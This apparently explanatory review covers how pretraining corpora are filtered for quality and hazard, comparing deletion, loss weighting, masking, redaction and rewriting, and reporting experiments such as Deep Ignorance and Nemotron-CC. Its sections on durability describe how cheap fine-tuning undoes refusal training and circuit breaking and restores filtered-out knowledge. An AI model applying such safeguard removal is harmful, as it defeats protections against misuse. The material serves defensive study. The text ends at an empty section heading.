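# Dropping, downweighting or rewriting documents that corpus classifiers flag

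## What does it mean for a classifier to flag a document, and what can then be done with it?

A large language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training. Developers assemble a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web, and train the model to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The corpus therefore largely determines what the model knows and how it tends to write. Some web text is spam, and a small amount explains things that developers don't want the model to be able to explain, such as how to make a virus spread more easily.

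Developers have long filtered their corpora for quality, and increasingly they also filter for hazard. For both, they use classifiers, small models that give every document a score. A document is flagged when its score crosses a chosen threshold. The developer can then delete it, show it to the model less often during training, hide or cut passages, rewrite it, or keep it with a warning label.

### How a corpus gets its scores

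Nobody can read a corpus of this size, and labelling it all with a large language model costs too much for most projects. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) estimates that labelling FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. Projects therefore usually have a large model label a sample, then train a much smaller model to imitate those labels.

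*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how FineWeb-Edu was built with that procedure. Its developers prompted Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to grade 460,000 random web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They then fitted a linear regression on 410,000 of the graded pages and used the other 50,000 to check it. The regression uses the output of an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Running this small scorer over FineWeb, the 15-trillion-token parent collection, took 6,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

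Hazard classifiers are built in much the same way, often with a first stage that takes less computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep biology that might help with a biological attack out of a model's training data. They used a language model to help list 6,178 technical terms and searched every document for them. More than 91 percent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. The rest could go on to a ModernBERT classifier, a small neural network that reads text, which they had trained on 198,184 examples, some chosen by experts and some labelled by Llama. Even the most thorough version of this pipeline added less than 1 percent to the computation of the training run.

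A small classifier trained on another model's labels also learns that model's mistakes. The FineWeb-Edu scorer did well on the 50,000 pages used to check it, but Llama had graded those pages too, so this check could not reveal Llama's own mistakes. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) trained a harm classifier on labels from GPT-4 Omni and found that most of its false alarms were pages that only report a hateful or violent incident. They traced some of these errors to the labelling prompt, which had also confused such reports with harmful content.

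### Thresholds, recall and precision

The threshold is the score that determines whether a document is flagged, and a small change to it can affect a lot of text. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score 3 or more, a total of 1.3 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 would keep 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues tried two thresholds on their ModernBERT classifier, whose scores range from 0 to 1. It removed about 2 percent of the documents for annealing (a late phase of pretraining on selected, higher-quality data) at a threshold of 0.5, and about 5 percent at 0.0105.

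A developer can divide classifier scores into bands and treat each band differently, instead of using a single cutoff. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2024) sorted web pages into 20 bands, grouped the bands into five quality levels, and rewrote the lowest-quality pages.

Recall and precision measure how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and a classifier flags 5,000 documents, including 900 of the hazardous ones. Its recall is 90 percent (900 of 1,000) and its precision is 18 percent (900 of 5,000). If the developer raises the threshold so that the classifier flags only 1,000 documents, 700 of them hazardous, precision rises to 70 percent, but recall falls to 70 percent and the classifier misses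 300 hazardous documents instead of 100.

At that threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged only 4,100 of 999,000 harmless documents, about 0.4 percent. Just 18 percent of the flagged documents were hazardous because hazardous text is so rare that even this low error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

Real filters show the same pattern. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98 percent on test documents and a precision between 44 and 58 percent. But more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, which inflates the precision. On the pretraining corpus, the list alone flagged 8.42 percent of documents, while the full pipeline, with its classifier threshold set at 0.5, flagged 0.94 percent. If the classifier was roughly right, only about one in nine of the documents the list flagged was hazardous.

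In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored their corpus from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe) with a publicly available safety classifier. They treated scores of 3 or above as harmful, which flagged 4.7 percent of distinct documents. They then had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reassess 975 documents that had scored 5. It confirmed 2.7 percent as severe and judged 61 percent benign. The false alarms included source code, spam and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle chemicals safely. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it gives no estimate of recall.

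Minder and colleagues kept the low threshold anyway because they only added a short comment to each flagged document. A needless comment on a harmless page does little damage, but deleting the page would do more. How much precision a developer needs therefore depends on what they do with flagged documents.

The scores also differ in meaning. The scale from 0 to 5 grades severity, whereas the ModernBERT output is a probability that a passage belongs to the hazardous class. A middling severity score can mean mild harm, while a middling probability can mean uncertainty about serious harm, and a developer may well want to treat those cases differently.

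### Good text can be dangerous text

Quality and hazard are separate measurements. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which built the small Hindi model LilMoo, used one large model to grade 320,000 documents twice, once for educational usefulness and once for toxicity, and treated the two grades as independent.

For toxic text the two scores may often agree, since a page of insults has little training value. For dangerous knowledge they can conflict. A clear virology paper that sets out its method step by step and explains why each step works is excellent training text. If the method makes a pathogen more transmissible, the same clarity and detail make the paper dangerous, because they help an attacker as well as a student. The expert-chosen hazardous examples in *Deep Ignorance* were all scientific papers. The team had enriched the annealing data with academic text, and the pipeline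 flagged documents there at more than twice the rate it did in the ordinary web data, using the same 0.5 threshold.

Filtering for quality can therefore concentrate hazardous science. Rathi and Radford (2026) saw a harmless case of this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They were studying how filtering removes medical knowledge, as a safe stand-in for more dangerous knowledge, so they needed models that had medical knowledge to begin with. Models trained on plain FineWeb did poorly on the relevant tests, so the pair switched to FineWeb-Edu, which had enough biomedical text.

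"Hazard" also needs splitting, because a developer may worry about a model's propensity, meaning how it tends to behave, or about its knowledge. Mendu and colleagues sort pages by intent. They label a page toxic if it promotes harm, and "topical" and worth keeping if it discusses harm neutrally, as in a tutorial on ethical hacking. This suits a developer worried about propensity much better than one worried about knowledge, because a hacking technique works the same whatever the author intended.

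### One formula for the treatments

An invented article illustrates how the treatments differ. A local newspaper in the town of Eastmere reports that a university laboratory has suspended its work on a bird virus after an inspection. Nearly all of the article's 1,000 tokens cover the inspectors, the neighbours and the university's response, but one 60-token paragraph describes how the scientists altered the virus, in enough detail for a specialist to follow.

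A classifier that sorts documents by intent should pass the article, but one that detects biological methods should flag it. *Deep Ignorance* flags a whole document if any chunk crosses the threshold, so those 60 tokens are enough to flag the article.

What the developer can do next is easiest to see in the quantity that pretraining tries to make small, the loss:

Loss = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ × [ −log p(xᵢₜ | earlier tokens of document i) ]

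Here xᵢₜ is the token at position t of document i, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it. The term −log p is close to zero when p is near 1 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total. The weight wᵢ sets how much the whole document counts, and the mask mᵢₜ is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that does not. Ordinary training sets every w and every m to 1. Before training, the developer may also replace the document xᵢ with an altered version, T(xᵢ).

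| Treatment | Change to the formula | The Eastmere article |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | w = 0 | All 1,000 tokens drop out of training |
| Downsampling | w = 1 for a random fraction of flagged documents, 0 for the others | At a keep rate of 20 percent, a one-in-five chance of staying in, whole |
| Loss weighting | w between 0 and 1 | Everything stays, at a fifth of the usual strength if w = 0.2 |
| Loss masking | m = 0 on chosen tokens | The model reads the technical paragraph but gets no training in predicting it |
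| Redaction | T(x) cuts or blanks out passages | The 60 tokens disappear and 940 remain |
| Recontextualization | T(x) is a new text with context and warnings | A language model retells the story and explains why such work worries inspectors |
| Labelling | T(x) is x plus a marker | All 1,000 tokens stay, with a warning attached |

Downsampling at a keep rate of 20 percent and loss weighting at 0.2 give flagged text the same total influence on average, but their effects differ when a fact appears in only one document. If the Eastmere article is the only place on the web that describes the method, downsampling has an 80 percent chance of removing the description and a 20 percent chance of keeping it at full weight. Loss weighting always keeps the description, but at 0.2 of full weight.

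Masking the loss on every token of a document is equivalent to giving the document a weight of zero, provided that no other text shares its training window. To train their filtered comparison model, Minder and colleagues left the harmful documents in place, each in its own window, and masked the loss on all their tokens. This kept every other document in the same order as in the unfiltered run. Deleting documents instead leaves fewer tokens than the training budget calls for. O'Brien and colleagues made up the difference by training for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text.

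Masking and redaction both spare the 940 harmless tokens, but they require a classifier that can find the right paragraph as well as the right document. Rathi and Radford compared the two, using a version of redaction that replaces each unwanted token with a "hidden" marker. If the paragraph after the technical one quotes an official's alarm at the method, a model trained with masking still sees what alarmed the official, so the article stays coherent. However, the model processes the description to predict what follows, and it may build up some internal representation of the method. Redaction prevents this but leaves a gap in the article.

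In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used both rewriting and labelling. They had Llama-3.1-8B retell harmful pages in a safer setting, such as a parent answering a child's questions, and separately inserted a tag that marks unsafe passages in the original text. The comments that Minder and colleagues added are a longer kind of label, written in the voice of the assistant they wanted the model to become. A label leaves the technical paragraph unchanged. Whether a rewrite removes the method depends on the instructions to the rewriting model, and an instruction to preserve the facts works against removing it when the facts themselves are hazardous.

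The weight w can also be greater than 1 or less than 0. The corpus that Minder and colleagues started from repeats its better documents two to seven times, equivalent to weights of 2 to 7, so a well-written hazardous paper could get extra weight unless a hazard score is used to lower it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made the weight negative, or nearly so. They removed medical documents from a corpus, again as a harmless stand-in, and then once every 50 training steps took a step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, to make the model predict it worse.

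Any of these treatments can be applied to the same flagged article. They differ in how much of the harmless reporting reaches the model and how much of the technical paragraph comes with it. Residual hazard is the hazardous information that a model can still learn from the treated corpus. The treatments can be compared by the useful text each one saves and the residual hazard it leaves.

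## Why does Nemotron-CC rewrite low-scoring text instead of discarding it?

NVIDIA built Nemotron-CC for very long training runs, which need more text than strict quality filters leave. Many low-scoring pages contain useful facts among errors and clutter, and a language model can rewrite them to keep the facts and remove the clutter. Later experiments support the idea, though the gains depend heavily on how the rewriting is done. NVIDIA has trained its large models without the lowest-scoring text, rewritten or not.

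### Strict filters leave too little text

Nemotron-CC is built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two earlier corpora from the same archive, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, keep only the pages that a quality classifier ranks highest. Su and colleagues estimate that this removes around 90 percent of the data. About 80 percent of the remaining text in each corpus is near-duplicates, which leaves 1 trillion unique tokens in DCLM and 0.2 trillion in FineWeb-Edu.

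Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens. Su and colleagues trained their own model on the same number, including 7.2 trillion from web pages. To reach 7.2 trillion, a developer would have to repeat DCLM's unique text about seven times, or FineWeb-Edu's 36 times. In earlier work the team cites, the benefit of repetition shrank after about four passes. Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are unique web text and 1.9 trillion were generated by a language model.

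Part of the increase came from switching to a tool that extracts more text from each web page, and from no longer applying hand-written filtering rules to high-scoring pages. Those rules, which low-scoring pages still had to pass, had removed 18 percent of the tokens that a classifier rated as high quality.

### From three scores to five levels

Su and colleagues scored every page with three classifiers. Two work like FineWeb-Edu's scorer and were trained on the same 460,000 sample pages, one with grades from a Mistral model and the other with grades from NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B. The third is DCLM's classifier, which was trained to recognize text that resembles answers to instructions or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

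Using several classifiers matters because they disagree so much. Nemotron-CC compared DCLM's classifier with FineWeb-Edu's on one snapshot of the web. Of the pages that at least one classifier rated high quality, only 10 percent got that rating from both.

To combine the three scores, Nemotron-CC ranked all pages by each classifier and cut each ranking into 20 equal bands, from 0 (worst) to 19 (best). A page's final band is the highest of its three, so a page in bands 4, 11 and 18 counts as an 18. A page ends up in band 6 or below only if all three classifiers put it in their bottom 35 percent. This rule favours keeping text. Applied to hazard scores, it would favour flagging, since one high score would be enough, which would raise recall and lower precision.

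The team then tested each band by taking a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and training it on 50 billion more tokens. The band under test supplied 34 percent of those tokens, and the usual mix supplied the rest. Band 19 gave much better benchmark results than any other band, while bands 12 to 18 hardly differed from one another. The team used these results to group the 20 bands into five levels.

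| Level | Bands | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens | Rewriting in the 2024 corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 | 12.6% | Five kinds of new text |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 | 11.5% | None |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 | 46.2% | None |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 | 20.4% | None |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 | 9.2% | Wikipedia-style paraphrase |

### Two kinds of rewriting

Nemotron-CC rewrites low-scoring text to remove noise and errors while keeping the useful information. It uses a prompt from WRAP, a 2024 method for rephrasing web pages, that asks for a paraphrase in Wikipedia-style English. Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, turned 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion. A fairly small model was enough because it only had to restyle existing text, not supply knowledge. Some of the 17 percent reduction came from removing noise, but the pipeline also dropped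 lines that were too long for the model and outputs shorter than 50 tokens.

The team rewrote high-scoring pages, which needed no cleaning, to get more text with the same content, so that a long training run would repeat the originals less often. The same model produced 500 billion tokens of passages followed by questions and answers, 373 billion of Wikipedia-style paraphrase, 304 billion of extracted knowledge, 203 billion of fact lists and 158 billion of condensed text. That is about 3.4 output tokens per input token, although the question-and-answer files include the original passages.

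The prompts for high-scoring text are strict about facts. The prompt for condensing text instructs the model to keep technical terms, important values and explanations of reasoning, and to add nothing. The prompt for extracting knowledge includes the instruction "Do not add or alter details."

The team left the middle levels alone for lack of time and computing power, and suggested rewriting medium-quality text as future work.

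### Does rewriting beat deletion?

To test the low-quality rewrites, Su and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. One model's training data included the original low-quality pages, and the other's included the rewritten versions. Rewriting raised the average benchmark score from 52.5 to 54.0. The published averages leave out one of the ten tasks listed; with it, the rise is from 53.9 to 55.3. The largest gain, from 36.9 to 41.6, was on a test of common-sense questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the score fell from 48.2 to 47.1.

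The Nemotron-CC team suggested that the rewriting model might have introduced false information, which could explain the drops on some tasks. They did not check whether the rewrites were accurate or faithful to the originals. They also trained only one model per condition, so a drop of about one point on MMLU could be chance.

This experiment compares rewriting low-quality pages with leaving them unchanged. It has no condition that leaves those pages out, so it cannot show that rewriting is better than deletion. A third model, trained on a mix with less low- and medium-quality text and eight repetitions of the high-quality pages, averaged 55.8. It scored higher than the model trained with the rewritten pages, but the two mixes differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

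Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, made the missing comparison between models trained with and without rewritten text. They trained the baseline models only on the top 10 percent of a web collection, repeated about four times. For the other models, they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rewrite every page in the collection, kept the 10 percent of rewrites that a classifier ranked highest, and mixed them with the same top web pages. About 82 percent of the added documents came from pages excluded from the baseline.

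A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture averaged 44.5 across 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, while the baseline averaged 42.0. On MMLU, the first model scored 44.7 percent and the baseline scored 32.6. A model whose training data came from a web collection twice as large, without any rewriting, averaged 42.5 and scored 35.6 percent on MMLU. Rewritten text worked as a supplement but not as a replacement, since a 1-billion-parameter model trained only on rewrites did worse than the baseline.

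Nguyen and colleagues also tested the Wikipedia-style rewrites that NVIDIA had made from lower-scoring pages. When they added these to the best web text, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 28.5, against 28.9 with deletion. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 36.0, or 36.8 when the rewrites made up 40 percent of the mixture, against 36.2 with deletion. Plain paraphrase therefore gained little or nothing over deletion in these tests. Their new method, ReWire, did better at both sizes.

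### Add knowledge, or stay faithful?

ReWire treats each web page as a first draft. It prompts a model to identify the page's purpose, plan how an expert would achieve it, and then write a better version. The model can fill gaps from its own knowledge, so a bad page can become a good document. In a sample of 10,000 pages, the quality of the rewrite was only weakly correlated with the quality of the original (a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

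One example in the paper starts from a page of machine-generated gibberish, with search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote" scattered through it. The rewrite is a clear guide to three ways of putting a spreadsheet into OneNote. Almost all of those instructions came from the model rather than the original page.

Such rewriting takes a lot of computing time. Nguyen and colleagues needed about 88,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 processors for every 100 billion tokens, and they generated about 400 billion. That is more than eight times the computing time that Su and colleagues used for one of their test models.

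Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, went the other way and trained much smaller models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, to improve pages without changing what they say. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. The reward for each rewrite was:

Reward = 3 × (quality of the rewrite − quality of the original) + M + S + L

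M is 1 if the rewrite is similar enough in meaning to the original by an automatic measure, and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the rewrite keeps the page's format, and L is 1 if it is at most 1.25 times as long as the original. Without these three terms, the rewriting model could earn a high reward for polished text that had drifted from its source.

Faithfulness to the original text helped. A model with 400 million parameters averaged 19.0 on 22 tasks when trained on filtered web text alone. Adding rewrites from a model trained only for quality raised the average to 19.5, and adding rewrites from one trained with all four terms raised it to 21.7. The rewrites kept 95 percent of the key points from the original pages. At the largest size tested, 2.8 billion parameters, WRAP's looser paraphrases scored 34.0, below the 35.4 from deletion, while RePro scored 36.7.

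ReWire and RePro differ on whether a rewriter should add knowledge, but both work better than deleting documents when a classifier checks the output and good web text makes up the rest of the mixture. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a synthetic corpus that has since outperformed one built from Nemotron-CC's synthetic text, by 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 points at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters respectively. Nearly all of this evidence is in English, though *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) tests rewriting in Portuguese.

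### NVIDIA went on to drop the lowest levels

Su and colleagues trained their own model on 15 trillion tokens. Its web text came only from the medium quality level and above, and only from the high level for the last 6 trillion tokens. The model scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for the Llama 3.1 model of the same size. The rewritten low-quality pages did not contribute to this score because they were not in the training data.

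NVIDIA has continued to rewrite low-scoring text instead of discarding it. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a second version of the corpus, which includes eight newer web snapshots and uses a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for most of the rewriting. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company extended rewriting to text at the medium-high level, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe larger models trained on similar web data.

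| Model report | Training tokens | Levels of original web text | Levels of rewritten web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, long run | 15 trillion | Medium, medium-high, high | High |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* | 20 trillion | Medium, medium-high, high | High |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 25 trillion | Medium, medium-high, high | Medium-high, high |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 25 trillion | Medium, medium-high, high | Medium-high, high |
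| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 trillion | Medium, medium-high, high | Medium, high |

The two lowest levels appear nowhere in the table, although web text is still the largest component. In the Ultra model, it makes up about 49 percent of the first training phase and 38 percent of the second. A likely reason is that rewriting a bad page takes about as much computation as rewriting a good one, and NVIDIA still had plenty of better pages to work on. When it wanted more high-quality English for the Nano model, it translated pages from nine other languages.

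At least one outside developer is stricter still. The training mix in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) uses Nemotron-CC's high level three times, the medium-high level once and the question-and-answer text twice. It leaves out the medium level, which is the largest of the five, and the two levels below it.

The popular view that Nemotron-CC rewrites low-scoring text instead of discarding it is truer of the 2024 dataset than of the models that followed. Developers delete the worst text, rewrite the best, and change how often the rest appears in training.

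### What a single quality score misses

All of these decisions depend on the five levels, and the levels are rough. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *PROPELLA-1*, audited 10,000 documents from each level. They used a small language model that labels each document on 18 properties, including writing quality, information density and commercial bias. Higher levels had better writing and denser information on average, but the high level still contained outright marketing, pages with little information and pages with parts missing.

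NVIDIA had a similar problem with its translated pages. After training of the Nano model began, the team noticed that advertisements and everyday conversations were getting high quality scores. An extra check with a large language model removed about 10.6 percent of the tokens from the released version, and benchmark results improved slightly.

Idahl and colleagues checked their labels only against those of another model, Gemini 3 Pro, just as the developers of FineWeb-Edu's scorer relied on another model's labels. They also had not yet trained a model on data selected with the labels. Still, content safety is one of the 18 properties, so a developer can tell a well-written page with harmful content from a badly written harmless one. A quality score would mark the first page for extra rewriting and the second for deletion.

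### In hazardous text, the facts may be the problem

Low-quality pages often contain useful information mixed with noise, so rewriting succeeds if it removes the noise and keeps the facts. In a hazardous document, the facts themselves may be what needs to be removed.

The Eastmere article has one technical paragraph. Under NVIDIA's prompt for condensed text, a model should keep technical terms, values and reasoning, and can cut padding. A model that follows those instructions well would be more likely to cut the neighbours' opinions than the method, so a larger share of the shortened article would be dangerous.

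A clearly written but dangerous virology paper could also land in the high level, where the pipeline would add a paraphrase, a condensed version, a fact list, an extract, and questions and answers. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that this variety is one reason Nemotron-CC trains such good models. In earlier experiments from the same series, models could reliably recall a fact once they had seen it written in varied forms. The same effect would help a model learn a dangerous method. A developer who rewrites for quality should therefore screen for hazard first, or the rewriting may produce more versions of the text they most want to remove.

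A rewriter that adds knowledge could also leave the corpus with more hazardous information than the original had. ReWire's model turned gibberish about spreadsheets into working instructions because it had learned how the software worked. If a page described a dangerous procedure vaguely or with steps missing, a capable model with the same prompt might fill in the gaps, unless it refused. A prompt that asks only for questions and answers may not prevent this. When Yu and Xiong tried NVIDIA's question-and-answer prompt with a newer model, they concluded that much of the benefit probably came from the model's own knowledge.

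Faithful rewriting avoids that risk but preserves hazardous content from the original. RePro's rewrites keep 95 percent of key points, which is good for a page about gardening but a failure if those points are the steps of a method for making a virus more transmissible. RePro's similarity check would not help, because it compares whole texts. A rewrite of the Eastmere article could probably pass the check with or without the short technical paragraph.

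Rewriting for quality and rewriting for safety also differ in which errors are acceptable. A quality rewriter can lose one fact in twenty without doing much harm, because the losses are spread over billions of pages and many of the facts appear elsewhere. But if a safety rewriter keeps one dangerous detail in twenty, one of those details may be the step that an attacker was missing. Benchmark averages can show that the lost facts are acceptable, but they are almost no help in judging the harm from the dangerous details that remain.

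Rewriting harmful text is most like rewriting low-quality text when the harm lies in how a page is written. A rewriter can remove the insults from an abusive post about a football match and keep the score, just as it can remove the advertisements from a spam page and keep the recipe. For dangerous knowledge, the rewriter needs instructions to leave some facts out, and it has to recognize which ones.

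## When does deleting flagged documents work, and when does it backfire?

Deletion works best against precise knowledge that only a small share of documents contain. In one experiment, it cut a model's above-chance accuracy on hazardous biology questions by about half, with little loss of general ability. It is less reliable against bad behaviour such as abuse, because a model that has rarely seen abusive text can be harder to correct later. Deletion also removes harmless documents, and it doesn't help when a user supplies the missing information.

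Many developers delete harmful text but publish little about the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters that removed or redacted sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that the recent ones mostly describe their filters in generic terms. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that train the same model with and without a filter.

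### Hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from the web. The last 50 billion, the annealing data, were half web text and half other material, mostly scientific papers and instruction-following examples.

The team trained one model on unfiltered data. For a second model, a strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from the team's keyword list. For a third, a weak filter did the same to the pretraining text, but it deleted flagged documents from the annealing data only if the ModernBERT classifier also scored them above 0.0105. To keep the amount of science about the same, the team replaced the deleted documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

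O'Brien and colleagues tested all three on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test used as a harmless proxy for knowledge useful in biological attacks. It has 1,273 questions with four options each. Some are easy to game, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore set aside 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 "robust" ones. In another version of the test, the options are not shown together, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

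| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Annealing documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Score on all WMDP-Bio questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Score on robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Score without seeing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average on four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

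Guessing would score 25 percent on any version of the biology test. On the robust questions, both filters lowered the model's score about halfway to that level. When the answer options weren't shown, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Some of their remaining lead over guessing on the robust questions may therefore have come from ruling out wrong answers.

The weak filter kept more text and did slightly better on the robust questions, though by only seven questions out of 868. The strong filter had small leads on the other two versions, so the two filters were about equally effective.

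These two models had the same pretraining filter, so the comparison covers only the last 9 percent of training. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with the classifier checking flagged documents in both phases. It scored 35.3 percent on the robust questions and 25.7 percent without the answer options. The strong filter scored 35.4 and 24.4 percent in the same set of results, which differs slightly from the set above. The general average was 57.4 percent with the classifier and 55.5 percent with the strong filter. Keeping documents that merely contain technical words therefore reduced safety very little.

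A filter might also lower test scores by removing exam-style text, which would leave the model with less practice in that format. To check this, the team gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained around two points on the robust questions, so the gap between them remained.

### Anthropic's experiment and the 33 percent

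In a similar experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*) deleted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew on a larger pool of documents so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions from WMDP, the wider test that includes WMDP-Bio, from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent.

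Chen and colleagues call this a 33 percent reduction. The raw score fell by only 9 percent, but a model that knew nothing would still get 25 percent by guessing, so they subtracted that first:

Share of knowledge kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model lost 33 percent of its advantage over guessing. Subtracting chance accuracy is reasonable, since no filter can stop a model from guessing correctly by luck, but it magnifies small errors when the original model was only a little better than chance. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could be several percentage points larger or smaller.

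On the robust questions, the same calculation gives a reduction of 47 percent for the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* and 51 percent for the weak one. The models, questions and targets differ too much for this to show whose filter was better. In both cases, much of the measured knowledge remained.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in tests and then fail as a filter. They tested their classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by Claude. A large model with written instructions about what to flag had the highest F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall), at 0.96. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Running the large model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team tried it as a second step after the small one. The resulting language model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained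 with no filter, whereas the small classifier alone produced the 33 percent reduction. Chen and colleagues suspect the two-step filter failed because real training documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote.

### Protein models without viruses

Deletion has also become the usual safeguard for open biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. They then tested each model on tasks that included predicting the effects of mutations.

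Filtering had more effect on larger models. The models' predictions for viral mutations were scored by their correlation with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect. From the smallest model size to the largest, this score rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. This is encouraging for developers of large models, and Rathi and Radford saw the same trend when they removed medical text from language models' training data.

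The loss varied widely around that average, depending on the virus. The biggest filtered model became much worse at predicting mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but lost almost nothing on the influenza family (0.018 across nine sets of laboratory results). The unfiltered models had been best at modelling retroviruses, so filtering could remove more ability there.

Filtering more broadly had limited benefit in the protein study, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, while the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. The broadest filter deleted 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but in models with 650 million parameters it raised the prediction error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

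### How hard is it to put the knowledge back?

An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone can download the model and fine-tune it (train it further on text they choose). After pretraining, developers can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a short fine-tuning run often undoes this.

Deleting flagged documents before pretraining is more durable than adding safeguards afterward. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology papers the filter had targeted. The filtering held up through all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best of the later safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, but did not restore the knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

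*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also found, in a smaller test, that a strict filter added little to the benefit of a weak one. A model that had unlearned a subject after pretraining recovered it in 50 fine-tuning steps, while recovery took 325 steps after weak filtering and 350 after strict filtering.

These barriers cost little to overcome, however. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 10 hours on one NVIDIA H200 and costs around $50. Restoring their own largest protein model to the level of the unfiltered one cost $47 to $79.

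Both estimates assume that the attacker already has the right data. For proteins that is realistic, because most viral sequences are in public databases. Hazardous documents may be harder to get. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect a dangerous collection to take more expertise to assemble than their mostly harmless one. But deleting a paper from a training corpus does not remove it from the web. An attacker can still train on dangerous text that is already in one place, though if it is scattered across millions of pages, much of the attacker's work is finding it again.

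### What if the information is in the prompt?

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 difficult questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked their models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements deletion. But no combination of safeguards worked when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstracts with the questions.

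How much this matters depends on who finds the abstract. A user who has to find it could also read it, so the model adds less, but a model with a search tool can find it for the user. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could train the model without hazardous biology and give only vetted researchers access to a database that supplies the missing information.

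### Harmless text that disappears too

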